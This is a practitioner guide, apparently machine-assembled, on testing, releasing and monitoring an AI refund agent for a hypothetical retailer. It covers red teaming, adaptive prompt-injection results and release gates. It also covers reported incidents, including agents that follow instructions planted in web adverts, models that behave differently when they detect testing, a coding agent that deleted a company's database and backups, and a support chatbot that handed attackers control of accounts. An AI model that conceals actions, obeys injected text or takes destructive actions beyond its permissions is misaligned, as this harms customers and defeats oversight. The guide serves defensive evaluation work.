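| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Whether a false claim in one conversation affects the next |
| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | Whether it accepts a forged message from the delivery agent |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | Whether one wrong price leads to hundreds of wrong refunds |
| ASI09 | Exploitation of people's trust in agents | Whether a persuasive but false summary gets a clerk's approval |
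| ASI10 | Rogue agents | Whether it conceals actions that the trace records |

The list is useful for finding gaps in testing, especially around ASI09, which a team would miss if it tested only the software. It is a security list, so it doesn't replace tests for unfair decisions.

### Red teaming

Fixed tests cover anticipated failures, and a team can repeat them on every version. Red teamers look for new failures and adapt to what the agent does. They are also better at finding problems that develop over a long conversation. Each failure they find becomes a new fixed test.

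IMDA recommends choosing testers to suit the purpose of the test. Security specialists know attack methods, subject experts recognise subtle harm, and ordinary users show how people behave. The retailer could combine a security specialist with refund clerks, who know the stories dishonest customers tell, and people who speak its customers' languages. At least some testers should come from outside the development team. All testers need a test environment, written limits on what they may try, and support if the work exposes them to distressing material.

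Red teamers can test a model without acting as attackers. In late 2024, IMDA brought together experts from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in language models. They found it fairly common in everyday use, and gender bias was the most frequent kind.

Software can make many more attempts than people can, but its attacks may not be tailored to the business. Advai, which tested Checkmate's scam-checking service, used 300 samples from one public set of attacks, 100 from another and 386 messages that people had written for the service. These 386 messages proved essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service. Gekker and colleagues report that their experts ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells red teaming, a conflict of interest they disclose.

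A red team that finds nothing provides only weak evidence of safety. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. Attackers who could adapt succeeded in up to 50% of cases, although the researchers had chosen 40 cases that were already vulnerable. AutoDojo found the same pattern with most of the defences that had blocked its fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that defences with almost perfect results on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

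An attack may also fail because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method of training models to resist hidden instructions and tests it with an adaptive attack. In most set-ups the attacking software never had a partial success to learn from, so it couldn't improve. The paper rightly does not count these failures as evidence of robustness.

The agent may also behave differently during testing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous behaviour could go unnoticed before release.

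The retailer should therefore report the effort behind a clean result. A risk manager learns much more from "Four people made 600 attempts over five days, could see the agent's instructions and adapted to its replies" than from "no vulnerabilities found". Still, four people testing for a week are few compared with everyone who might try to defraud a shop in a year, so the $100 limit and the restriction to the original card should stay in place however well the agent does in testing.

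## Release decisions and integration with existing engineering tools

Some of the retailer's customers have lost their order number. An early version of the refund agent looked them up by surname and opened other customers' orders, so the live version, 14, passes these cases to a clerk. In a hypothetical change, a developer proposes searching by surname and postcode together. The change adds one tool and two sentences of instructions, but it lets the agent read records it couldn't read before. Before version 15 goes live, the retailer has to know exactly what it tested, what the results were and who approved the release.

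### One change and seven tools

A company that writes its own software probably has most of the necessary tools already. The main work is connecting them, so that everyone can tell which version a result or an approval belongs to.

| Tool | What it does with the change | What it passes on | What the evidence record keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Stores the new search tool and the history of edits | A number that identifies this exact set of files | That number, the author, the reviewer and the reason for the change |
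| Model and prompt register | Lists the model, instructions, documents, tools and permissions in version 15 | One version number for the whole agent | The full list |
| Automated build | Assembles the software and runs ordinary code tests | A package and its fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the contents | The fingerprint and the code test results |
| Test runner | Runs the test cases in the test environment | A trace and the final records for each run | Versions of the test cases, graders and environment |
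| Trace store | Keeps the traces with the graders' scores | Scores and links to failed runs | The scores and links |
| Approval ticket | Shows the results beside the pass marks and collects decisions | Approval or refusal of one fingerprint | Approvers, date, known limits and exceptions |
| Deployment system | Installs only a package whose fingerprint has approval | The live version number, which goes into every new trace | Release dates, share of customers and the version to restore |

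The fingerprint lets the retailer confirm that the agent it releases is the one it tested. If a manager relaxes the agent's instructions on an administration screen after version 15 has passed, the test results will be for a different agent from the one customers use. Many companies keep instructions outside the code so that business staff can edit them. This is fine if the fingerprint covers the instructions and every edit produces a new version number.

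The evidence record can be one page per version with links to the other tools, but links can break. If the trace store deletes traces after 30 days, someone reviewing the release a year later will find the scores but not the conversations they came from. The retailer should therefore copy failed test runs into the record. This raises no privacy problem if the test customers are fictional. To check that the record works, someone outside the team can pick a refund from last month and try to find out which version issued it and who approved that version.

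### A common format for traces

The retailer's test runner, trace store and monitoring dashboard may come from different suppliers, but they all need to read the same traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for recording how software behaves. Its *AI Agent Observability* argues that agents need a common format too, because suppliers' own formats would lock customers in. Some agent frameworks can already record traces in OpenTelemetry's format, while others need a separate library.

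An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans, each of which records one timed operation, such as a model call. The project's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of the fields in a span. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists about 50 fields. The table shows those most useful to a deployer, along with `error.type`, which OpenTelemetry uses for all kinds of software.

| Field | What it records | Example from the refund agent |
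|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | The agent's version | 15 |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The conversation an operation belongs to | Every step about one broken kettle |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of operation | A model call, a tool call or a document search |
| `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` | The model requested and the model that answered | Two names that should match the approved model |
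| `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The tool, the details sent to it and its response | Refund tool, $60, confirmation number |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | The amount of text processed | The basis for the cost of a conversation |
| `error.type` | The kind of error that ended an operation | The payment system timed out |
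| `gen_ai.evaluation.name` and `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` | A measure and its score | Clear reason for refusal, 1 |

The list has no field for a guardrail's verdict or the final state of an order. The retailer would have to add its own fields, which other products may not recognise.

Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, traces leave out the customer's messages, the agent's replies and its instructions unless the company chooses to record them, because the text is likely to contain personal data. But an AI judge needs the text of a reply to score it. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, advises companies to decide beforehand where they will capture full text, what they will filter out, how long they will keep it and who may read it. The retailer could record everything in its test environment and mask names and addresses in live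 traces.

The conventions are still unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August they had the status "Development" and no official release, according to Wang. Greptime (2026) lists revisions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including the renaming of `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alert that still used the old name would never go off. OpenTelemetry therefore tells makers of older recording software not to switch versions by default, so that users choose when to move. Rubinlake's consultancy note *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* recommends pinning the version of the conventions in use, and the retailer should note that version in its evidence record.

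Adopting the format now still seems better than waiting for a stable release, since translating a few renamed fields is much less work than replacing a supplier's private format. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, adds that companies can reuse the sampling and redaction rules they already have for other software. Groves works for Datadog, and TrueFoundry published Wang's article. Both companies sell products that use the format, so they benefit from its adoption. Wang concedes that, even with a common format, a company switching suppliers must still move its custom fields and saved queries.

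### Evaluation tools and lock-in

The retailer needs evaluation tools to calculate scores, because OpenTelemetry can only carry them from one product to another. These tools differ more by function than by licence.

| Function | Typical open-source tool | Typical commercial service | What the company should keep itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running test cases | A library that developers add to the automated build | A hosted runner with schedules and reports | Test cases in plain files |
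| Storing traces | Software on the company's own servers | Storage, search and access controls for a fee that grows with use | Traces in a common format |
| Scoring | Rules and judge instructions that anyone can read and change | Ready-made scores, sometimes with hidden instructions | The scoring guide and the clerks' labels |
| Attacking the agent | Public sets of attacks | Attacks that the supplier updates, sometimes with specialist staff | Every attack that succeeded |
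| Review by people | Basic screens, or none | Screens that assign cases and collect labels | The labels and the reasons for them |

Open-source tools still cost money because someone has to maintain them, and any AI judge they call runs on a paid model or the company's own hardware. Ready-made scores save time but still need calibration. Microsoft's evaluation toolkit, for example, can check whether an agent understood the request, called the right tools with the right details and kept to its task, but the retailer still needs its clerks to check whether those scores match correct refund decisions.

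The ownership of a tool can change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), a developer's blog post, reports that the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026 and that Cisco announced in April that it intended to buy Galileo. Both products record and evaluate what AI applications do. A takeover needn't harm customers, but the new owner may change the price or the format. The retailer would find its clerks' labelled cases hardest to replace, since they took hundreds of hours to make. It can test how easily it could switch tools by exporting one release's cases, traces and labels and trying to reproduce the results in another tool.

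A purchased agent is a harder problem because its supplier may not share any traces, so the contract matters most. The eGov AU government technology blog post *Singapore’s agentic AI framework gives government a practical path forward* (2026) recommends that agencies' contracts cover audit logs, tool permissions, changes to the model and prompts, and the ability to disable a single function quickly. A retailer could ask for the same terms, plus a test account and notice before each change.

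If the supplier refuses to share the agent's traces, the retailer can still record the customer's messages and the agent's replies if they pass through its website, and log every request the agent makes to its order and payment systems. These logs would show a $60 refund to the wrong card, but not whether the document search or the model caused it. The retailer could reasonably lower the refund limit and have clerks do more checks. If an agent handles money, a supplier's refusal to disclose traces even after an incident is a good reason to buy elsewhere.

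### The release gate

A release gate works best as a rule that the deployment system can apply by itself. The retailer's rule could allow a version to go live only under these conditions:

1. No test run contains a blocking failure, such as a disclosure of another customer's data.
2. Every other measure with a pass mark meets it at the less favourable end of its 95% confidence interval, or has an exception that is still in date.
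3. Everyone with the power to stop the release has seen the results, and nobody has stopped it.

Version 15 passes 279 of 300 cases in its fast test, compared with 270 for version 14, so the developers propose it for release. The full test then runs each case eight times and adds 2,000 past refund requests. These results are invented.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result for version 15 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
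| Wrong refund decisions | At most 1%, with 95% confidence | 9 in 2,000 | Pass |
| Refunds above $100 without approval | None | None | Pass |
| False confirmations | None | None | Pass |
| Missed safety reports | None | None | Pass |
| Disclosure of personal data | None | 1 in 2,400 runs | Block |
| Simple cases passed to clerks | For information only | Down from 9% to 4% | Recorded |

Nine errors in 2,000 are comfortably within the limit, because the true error rate is probably below 0.8%. However, the agent also disclosed one customer's address to another, which blocks the release regardless of the error rate. This happened in one of the eight runs of a single case. The new search returned two customers with the same surname in the same block of flats, and the agent listed both addresses and asked the customer which was theirs. A fast test, which runs each case once, would probably have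 missed this.

The retailer has already decided that savings should not justify a loss of privacy. That rule applies even if version 15 helps many more customers than it harms, as the head of customer service might argue. A better option than releasing or abandoning the version is to change the order system so that the search returns a record only after the customer confirms the email address on the order. The developers then add the failed conversation to the fixed tests and put version 16 through the full test, since the extra question may cancel some of the gains.

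Suppose version 16 discloses nothing but explains only 262 of 300 refusals clearly, when the retailer requires 270. The retailer could reasonably grant an exception. It should state the measure, the result, the reason for accepting it and any extra control, such as a clerk who reviews refusals each morning. The head of customer service signs the exception, which expires after 30 days. If the explanations haven't improved by then, the deployment system restores version 14. Expiry needs an automatic consequence because the team may otherwise never fix the problem.

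A strict gate can also keep a bad version in use. If version 14 turns out to have the same privacy fault as the new version, and has it more often, blocking the new version protects nobody. The retailer should then treat the fault as a live incident and turn off order searches in both versions. This should not require a full test, because staff will hesitate to remove a permission or restore an approved version if the process is slow.

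### Which changes need which tests

Microsoft calls testing the whole system after a change "non-negotiable", but not every change needs every test. The retailer's fast set runs the 300 cases once, with fixed tests for privacy and known attacks. The full set runs those cases eight times, adds the 2,000 past requests and repeats the tests for unfairness, harmful content and manipulation. The fast set costs about $60 to run and the full set about $880, not counting any attacks or work by clerks.

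| Change | What could go wrong | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Almost anything, including how it calls tools and what it refuses | Full |
| Instructions | A new sentence alters decisions it wasn't meant to affect | Fast after each edit, full before release if the edit concerns payments, refusals or personal data |
| Documents | The search finds the wrong passage, or a document contains hidden instructions | Fast, with new cases for the changed passage; full if the refund policy changes |
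| Tools | The agent sends the wrong details or uses the tool at the wrong time | Full if the tool changes records or reads personal data, otherwise fast |
| Permissions | A mistake that was harmless before now succeeds | Full when the agent gains access, fast when it loses access |
| User group | New languages, products or kinds of request | Full, with new cases written for the group |

The effects of changing a document are easy to underestimate. If someone adds a delivery page that says refunds can take 14 days, the agent may start telling customers that they have only 14 days to return faulty goods. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the latest version of IMDA's framework recommends robust change management to stop small modifications from causing larger effects.

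Losing access needs a test as well, because an agent that can no longer issue a replacement may still promise one.

When tests are expensive, developers may save up ten changes and test them together. If the result gets worse, they won't know which change was responsible. A fast set that finishes within an hour removes most of the temptation to do this. The retailer can then combine changes for the full test once each has passed the fast set by itself.

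### Silent model updates

The retailer controls its own changes, but the model's supplier can also change the agent without telling anyone. Suppliers often offer a model under a general name that refers to whichever version is current. In OpenTelemetry's example values, the requested model is `gpt-4`, but the model that answered is a specific version, `gpt-4-0613`. If the supplier switches the general name to a newer version, the agent's behaviour may change even though the retailer's code and version number stay the same.

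Version pinning means requesting the exact model version that passed the tests. The retailer should pin the AI judge's model too. When the response field is available, OpenTelemetry's conventions require it to hold the exact name of the model the supplier used. The deployment system can compare this name with the approved one and raise an alert if they differ.

This check can miss a gateway passing requests to a different provider from the one it appears to use, or a supplier changing its content filters or servers without renaming the model. Running the fast set weekly, at about $60 a run, gives some protection against both. It is also the best protection available for a bought-in agent whose supplier doesn't allow pinning.

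Pinning only postpones the change. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, and the retailer may then have a few months to test a replacement. It should record the retirement date in the model register as soon as the supplier announces it. The retailer also can't safely fall back to version 14 once the model it uses is retired.

### Releasing in stages

Even a full test misses some of what real customers do, so passing the gate should admit version 16 only to the first stage of its release.

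| Stage | What version 16 does | When it moves on | When it goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without effect | Proposes decisions on real requests while clerks handle them | After 500 requests, once staff have reviewed every disagreement | Any blocking failure, or a pattern of wrong proposals |
| 5% of customers | Handles their conversations; clerks check every refund decision afterwards | After 500 decisions with fewer than 10 errors | Any blocking failure, or the tenth error |
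| 25% of customers | The same, with checks on a random sample | After a month without a rollback | The same conditions, applied to the sample |
| All customers | Normal service | – | The limits set for live monitoring |

In the first stage, often called shadow mode, the agent can look up orders, but its refund requests go to a simulated payment service. If its decision differs from a clerk's, an experienced colleague judges which is right without knowing which one came from the agent. Shadow mode is good for testing decisions but poor for testing conversations, because the customer is answering the clerk's questions rather than the agent's.

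The second stage needs enough decisions to reveal a problem. Five per cent of the retailer's customers produce about 500 refund decisions a month, which would take clerks 25 hours to check at three minutes each. The chance of ten or more errors in 500 decisions is about 3% if the agent's true error rate is 1%, and about 93% if it is 3%. The rollback rule therefore catches a seriously bad version without often rolling back an acceptable one. It can't reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from 1.5%, so the larger test has to come first. A rule based on time, such as one week without problems, would be much weaker because a week at this stage brings only about 115 decisions.

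The retailer should choose the 5% at random, because volunteers, or customers of one small product line, may have simpler problems than everyone else. It should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, so that someone who writes again the next day gets the same one. Microsoft recommends running versions side by side and comparing them before full deployment.

Rolling back restores the old agent but doesn't recover money already paid out. The retailer also needs a list of every customer the faulty version dealt with, which it can get by searching the traces for the version number. It should rehearse the rollback before release, restoring the old model, instructions, documents and permissions together. If version 16 has stored notes in a new format, the rehearsal will show whether version 14 can still read them. When no approved version is available, the clerks take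 over, so they need to know that they may suddenly have 10,000 refund decisions a month to make again.

### The Singapore government and Google sandbox

The Singapore government ran a controlled trial, the AI Agents Sandbox, to find out how agents behave before relying on them. Teo, in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*, announced that Google would give agencies early access to Project Mariner, a tool for building agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and using websites much as a person would. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026), the sandbox began in August 2025 and ran for about four months. The agency worked with Google, IMDA and the government's technology agency, GovTech, and the partners published their findings in May 2026.

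The first of the three uses tried was checking government websites. The agent measured response times, tested search functions, and found the inactive pages, filler text and wrong web addresses that the testers had planted. Unlike traditional scripts, which follow fixed steps, the agent could interpret pages that changed.

The second use was testing the safety of chatbots before release. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks* reports that the agents entered test prompts with almost full accuracy across languages and formats. This saves tedious work, but typing a prompt correctly is much easier than judging the answer. Early on, the model's content filters interrupted the testing because the prompts looked harmful. A retailer that tests with hostile messages may have the same problem, and it should record any test stopped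 by a filter as unfinished rather than passed.

In the third use, an agent helped people apply for social assistance. It guided them through the whole application and asked about missing or inconsistent details, such as incomplete financial information. It also made the most worrying mistakes. The testers gave it personal information that the application didn't need, and in a significant number of cases it entered some of this in the form, only occasionally asking a person first. Sometimes it misread text on a page as an instruction and went to other, potentially malicious websites. Screenshots were another privacy risk because they could capture any financial details or identity numbers on the screen.

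The testers also placed malicious instructions in web content such as advertisements, which could deceive the agents into harmful actions. The Cyber Security Agency recommends controlled testing followed by gradual deployment. Riskier actions may need approval in advance, while people can review less risky ones afterwards if the results are reversible and those affected can get them corrected. The retailer's $100 limit follows the same logic.

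The published accounts are more useful as a list of failures than as evidence of efficiency. The official summary gives no error rates and no comparison with how long staff would have taken, and Google was helping to assess its own technology. None of the three agents paid out money, but a retailer could still turn the form-filling failure into a test case by giving the refund agent a customer's date of birth that the refund doesn't require and checking that the date never appears in a tool call.

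## Monitoring in production and responding to failures

Suppose version 16 of the refund agent has passed every stage of its release and now serves all the retailer's customers. New products arrive each week, the supplier updates its servers, and some customers share tips on getting money out of the agent. The retailer needs to notice when the agent gets worse and know what to do in the first hour.

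### NIST's review of monitoring

There is no accepted method for monitoring AI in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) examines what makes this difficult. It draws on 87 papers and three online workshops in April and May 2025, which had more than 250 participants from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. The report sorts participants' remarks and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The signals in the third column are suggestions for the retailer.

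| Category | Question | Signal for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Wrong decisions in a weekly random sample |
| Operational | Is the service steady across all its systems? | Share of refund requests that time out |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Customers who write again about the same refund within a week |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to send money to a card that did not pay for the order |
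| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Conversations still on file after their deletion date |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it have wide effects on people? | Valid claims refused, by the language the customer writes in |

Participants said that they lacked trusted standards and that it was often unclear what to monitor or how to respond to an anomaly. Logs sit in separate systems that are hard to connect. Drift is hard to detect, there are few correct answers to compare with, and people can't keep up with the volume. Companies also have little incentive to tell each other about incidents. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers, so researchers may be neglecting something practitioners worry about.

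The report lists difficulties but doesn't test any remedies. NIST still lists as open questions how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks. The retailer can use the six categories as a checklist, but it has to work out the methods itself.

### From a live conversation to a reviewed case

When the agent refunds a $60 kettle, the trace store records the trace with the agent's version number. The retailer should collect every trace rather than a sample, because after an incident it will need to find everyone affected by the same fault. The order and payment systems keep their own logs, so those logs and the trace need to share a conversation number.

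Next, the software replaces names, addresses and card numbers with codes. A separate, restricted file links the codes to real customers, so the retailer can still find customers it owes money. The check for replies that contain another customer's address has to run before this masking, because it must compare the real addresses.

Rules then check every risky action. For each refund, they confirm that the total paid on the order is within the agent's limit, that the money went to the original card, and that the payment system returned a confirmation number before the agent told the customer about the refund. Some of these checks deliberately repeat what the guardrails do, because a guardrail can fail or someone can switch it off.

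An AI judge scores a sample of conversations, perhaps 2,000 of the month's 40,000, on criteria that rules can't check, such as whether a refusal gives the real reason. The retailer has to correct these scores using the judge's known error rates.

Clerks review 500 randomly chosen refund decisions a week, plus every case that a rule, the judge or a complaint has marked as suspicious. The random cases take about 25 hours a week. Both kinds should arrive in one mixed list without labels, because a clerk who knows that a case was marked as suspicious will look harder for a fault.

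Finally, the retailer compares the results with those from the release tests. The comparison is fair only if the clerks use the same scoring guide and the retailer compares simple and difficult requests separately.

### Why reviewing only suspicious cases misleads

Random cases are dull to review and most of them are fine, so a manager short of clerks will be tempted to drop them. These invented results for one month show what the retailer would lose by dropping them.

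| | Decisions | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as suspicious | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Not marked | 9,600 | 40 | 0.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Suppose clerks review only the 400 suspicious decisions and find 60 errors. Dividing the errors by the 400 reviewed decisions gives an error rate of 15%, which is far too high, while dividing them by all 10,000 decisions gives 0.6%, which is too low. Neither figure reliably shows trends. If someone improves the rule that selects suspicious cases, the 15% will rise even though the agent hasn't changed.

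A new kind of error does more damage because existing rules may not flag it. Suppose the agent starts to miscalculate refunds on discounted bundles. The amounts look plausible, so no rule flags them, and the errors among unflagged decisions rise from 40 to 240. The true error rate is now 3%, but clerks who review only flagged cases still find 60 errors.

A random sample of 2,000 decisions would contain about 20 errors before the change and 60 after it. The retailer can make the estimate more precise by adding what it knows about the suspicious cases. If the sample includes 1,920 unmarked decisions, eight of them wrong, then:

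Estimated errors = 60 + 9,600 × (8 / 1,920) = 100

This reduces the margin of error from about 0.4 to 0.3 percentage points, because clerks have checked every case marked as suspicious and only the unmarked cases remain uncertain.

### Drift in inputs, behaviour and outcomes

| What drifts | Example | Where it shows | When the retailer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | After a sale, 30% of requests concern bundles, up from 10% | Requests by product and reason | The same day |
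| Behaviour | The agent asks half of customers for a photo, up from a fifth | Tool calls, refusals and handovers | The same day |
| Outcomes | The agent refuses more valid claims | Clerks' reviews, then complaints and bank disputes | Days to months later |

Inputs, behaviour and outcomes can each change without the others. Requests change every January as people return presents, but the agent may handle them well, so an alert on inputs is a reason to investigate rather than evidence of a fault. Behaviour can change while inputs stay the same if the supplier alters the model. Outcomes can get worse with no visible change in either, for example when a manufacturer shortens its guarantee and the agent continues to apply the old terms.

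Outcomes matter most and take longest to learn. Rao and colleagues cite research by Dolin and others finding that the correct answers for live cases are often late, expensive or never available. A customer who got too little money may not notice until the bank statement comes, and one whose valid claim the agent refused may simply shop elsewhere. The clerks' weekly reviews give an earlier estimate, but a clerk reading a trace can't see whether the money reached the customer's account.

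The delay can also make recent results look better than they are. Suppose that by the end of May the retailer has received 90 complaints about March's decisions and 45 about May's. March's customers have had two more months to complain, so the lower figure for May doesn't show that the agent has improved. The retailer should count only complaints that arrive within 30 days of each decision, which means it won't have a complete figure for May until the end of June.

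### A control chart for refund errors

The number of errors in the weekly sample will go up and down by chance. A control chart plots the number each week against a limit that chance alone would rarely reach. The retailer uses 1% as its baseline error rate and reviews 500 random decisions a week:

Expected errors = 500 × 0.01 = 5

Standard deviation = √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 2.22

Upper limit = 5 + 3 × 2.22 = 11.7

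The alarm therefore goes off at 12 errors. Control charts usually set the limit at three standard deviations, and the table shows how that limit performs here.

| True error rate | Expected errors a week | Chance of an alarm in one week | Chance of an alarm within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1.5% | 7.5 | 8% | 28% |
| 2% | 10 | 30% | 76% |
| 3% | 15 | 82% | 99.9% |

A rise in the error rate to 3% sets off the alarm in the first week about four times in five, and a false alarm comes about once in 190 weeks. The chart is much slower to detect small changes. A rise to 2% would cost the retailer an extra $4,000 a month, and there is a 24% chance that a month would pass without an alarm. Adding up the errors over four weeks and setting a second alarm at 30 errors in 2,000 decisions raises the chance of catching a rise to 2% in that time from 76% to about 96%, with the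 same 2% chance of a false alarm.

If the agent's usual error rate is only 0.5%, an alarm based on a 1% rate will be slow to detect a decline in performance. The same calculation with a 0.5% baseline gives a weekly alarm threshold of eight errors.

Weeks with unusually few recorded errors also deserve attention. An agent that makes 500 decisions a week with a 1% error rate would have an error-free week only 0.7% of the time. If no errors are recorded, the agent may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped reading its decisions.

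After an alarm, the retailer should first read the 12 cases. If nine involve the same new air fryer, it has a specific fault to fix. If the cases have nothing in common, it should check whether a new clerk is applying the scoring guide more strictly. The chart is unsuitable for failures that are never allowed, such as disclosing an address, because a single one is enough to open an incident.

### Which actions need a person's approval

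Monitoring finds mistakes after the agent has made them. For some actions that is too late, so a person has to approve them first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how easily the company can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Software blocks the most dangerous actions unconditionally, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person.

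| Treatment | Refund agent's actions |
|---|---|
| Always block | Paying a card that did not pay for the order; opening another customer's order |
| Always allow | Searching the policy; refunding up to $100 in total on one order |
| Ask a clerk | Refunding more than $100; replacing a product that may be dangerous |

Companies can also make agents' actions easier to undo. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Nobody could have intervened in time. The hosting company later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The retailer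 could similarly hold unusual refunds for a day before paying them.

### How people come to approve by habit

Approval protects customers only if the person giving it considers the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, often by turning on a mode that stopped the prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. These are reported failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

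The best evidence about what to show reviewers comes from a small experiment. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or reject 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions, though in many cases the final step looked harmless by itself. For example, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent had copied the full invoice data into a file and asked to send the auditor that file. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different screen.

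| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

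People who saw only a short description, as in an ordinary approval prompt, approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter. The difference between the log and the statement of the combined effect could be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The analysis was exploratory, and the volunteers came from social media. Real reviewers may do worse, because far fewer than half of the requests they see are unsafe, which gives them less reason to expect one.

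The refund agent's two $70 payments on a $140 coffee machine are the same kind of problem, because each payment is within the limit. A clerk asked to approve the second payment should therefore see a line such as "This would bring refunds on this order to $140; the agent paid $70 this morning." A program should produce that line from the payment records, because the agent's own report of what it paid may be wrong.

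Letting people write their own rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants were asked to approve each action as it came up. Others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The retailer should therefore set its "never" rules centrally, in the payment system, rather than leave them to each clerk.

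Reviewers also seem to approve more out of habit as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews in seven months. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

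Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that the agents may have improved. Better code could also explain the drop in comments. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that repeated approval can also come from fatigue and pressure to deliver. A clerk with 80 requests to clear before lunch may approve them without reading them, even if she knows she should.

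### Measuring reviewers' attention

The retailer can test whether its clerks are paying attention by planting requests with known faults among the real ones. Suppose clerks approve or reject 1,000 refunds above $100 each month. Someone outside the team adds 40 invented requests, such as a refund for an item the customer never returned. A simulated payment service handles any that the clerks approve. If they reject 30 of the 40, they catch 75% of the planted errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. One month of results is enough to detect serious inattention but not to rank individual clerks.

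The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are all obvious, the catch rate will overstate how well clerks catch real errors, and if they follow a pattern, clerks will learn to spot it. An experienced colleague should also recheck some rejected requests, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

The override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that clerks reject or change, is easy to collect but almost impossible to interpret on its own. It is more useful alongside the share of planted errors that clerks catch.

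| | Clerks catch most planted errors | Clerks miss most planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Low override rate** | The agent is probably doing well | Clerks are probably approving by habit |
| **High override rate** | The agent makes many mistakes, or clerks disagree with the policy | Clerks may be overruling the agent for poor reasons |

If the catch rate falls, the retailer should first adjust the clerks' workload. It can let rules handle the safe requests, so that clerks have fewer to review and more time for each. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and having someone recheck long unbroken runs of approvals.

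### An account-recovery failure at Meta

An agent with access to accounts can let attackers take them over if it fails and nobody notices, as happened at Meta in 2026. In March, the company expanded its AI customer support across Facebook and Instagram and promoted it for recovering accounts and resetting passwords (Computing, *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*). Attackers then asked the chatbot to change the email address on other people's Instagram accounts, and it did so without checking who they were, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The attackers reset the passwords and locked the owners out. Their targets included the Obama White House account and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

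The breach began on 17 April and affected 20,225 people, according to a filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026). Meta discovered it more than six weeks later, on 31 May, the filing states. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June, attributes the breach to a vulnerability in High Touch Support, an AI-assisted recovery tool. The Decoder reported that Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the reset links and made affected users choose new passwords. But hijackings reportedly continued for a day after Meta had announced a fix, according to The Next Web.

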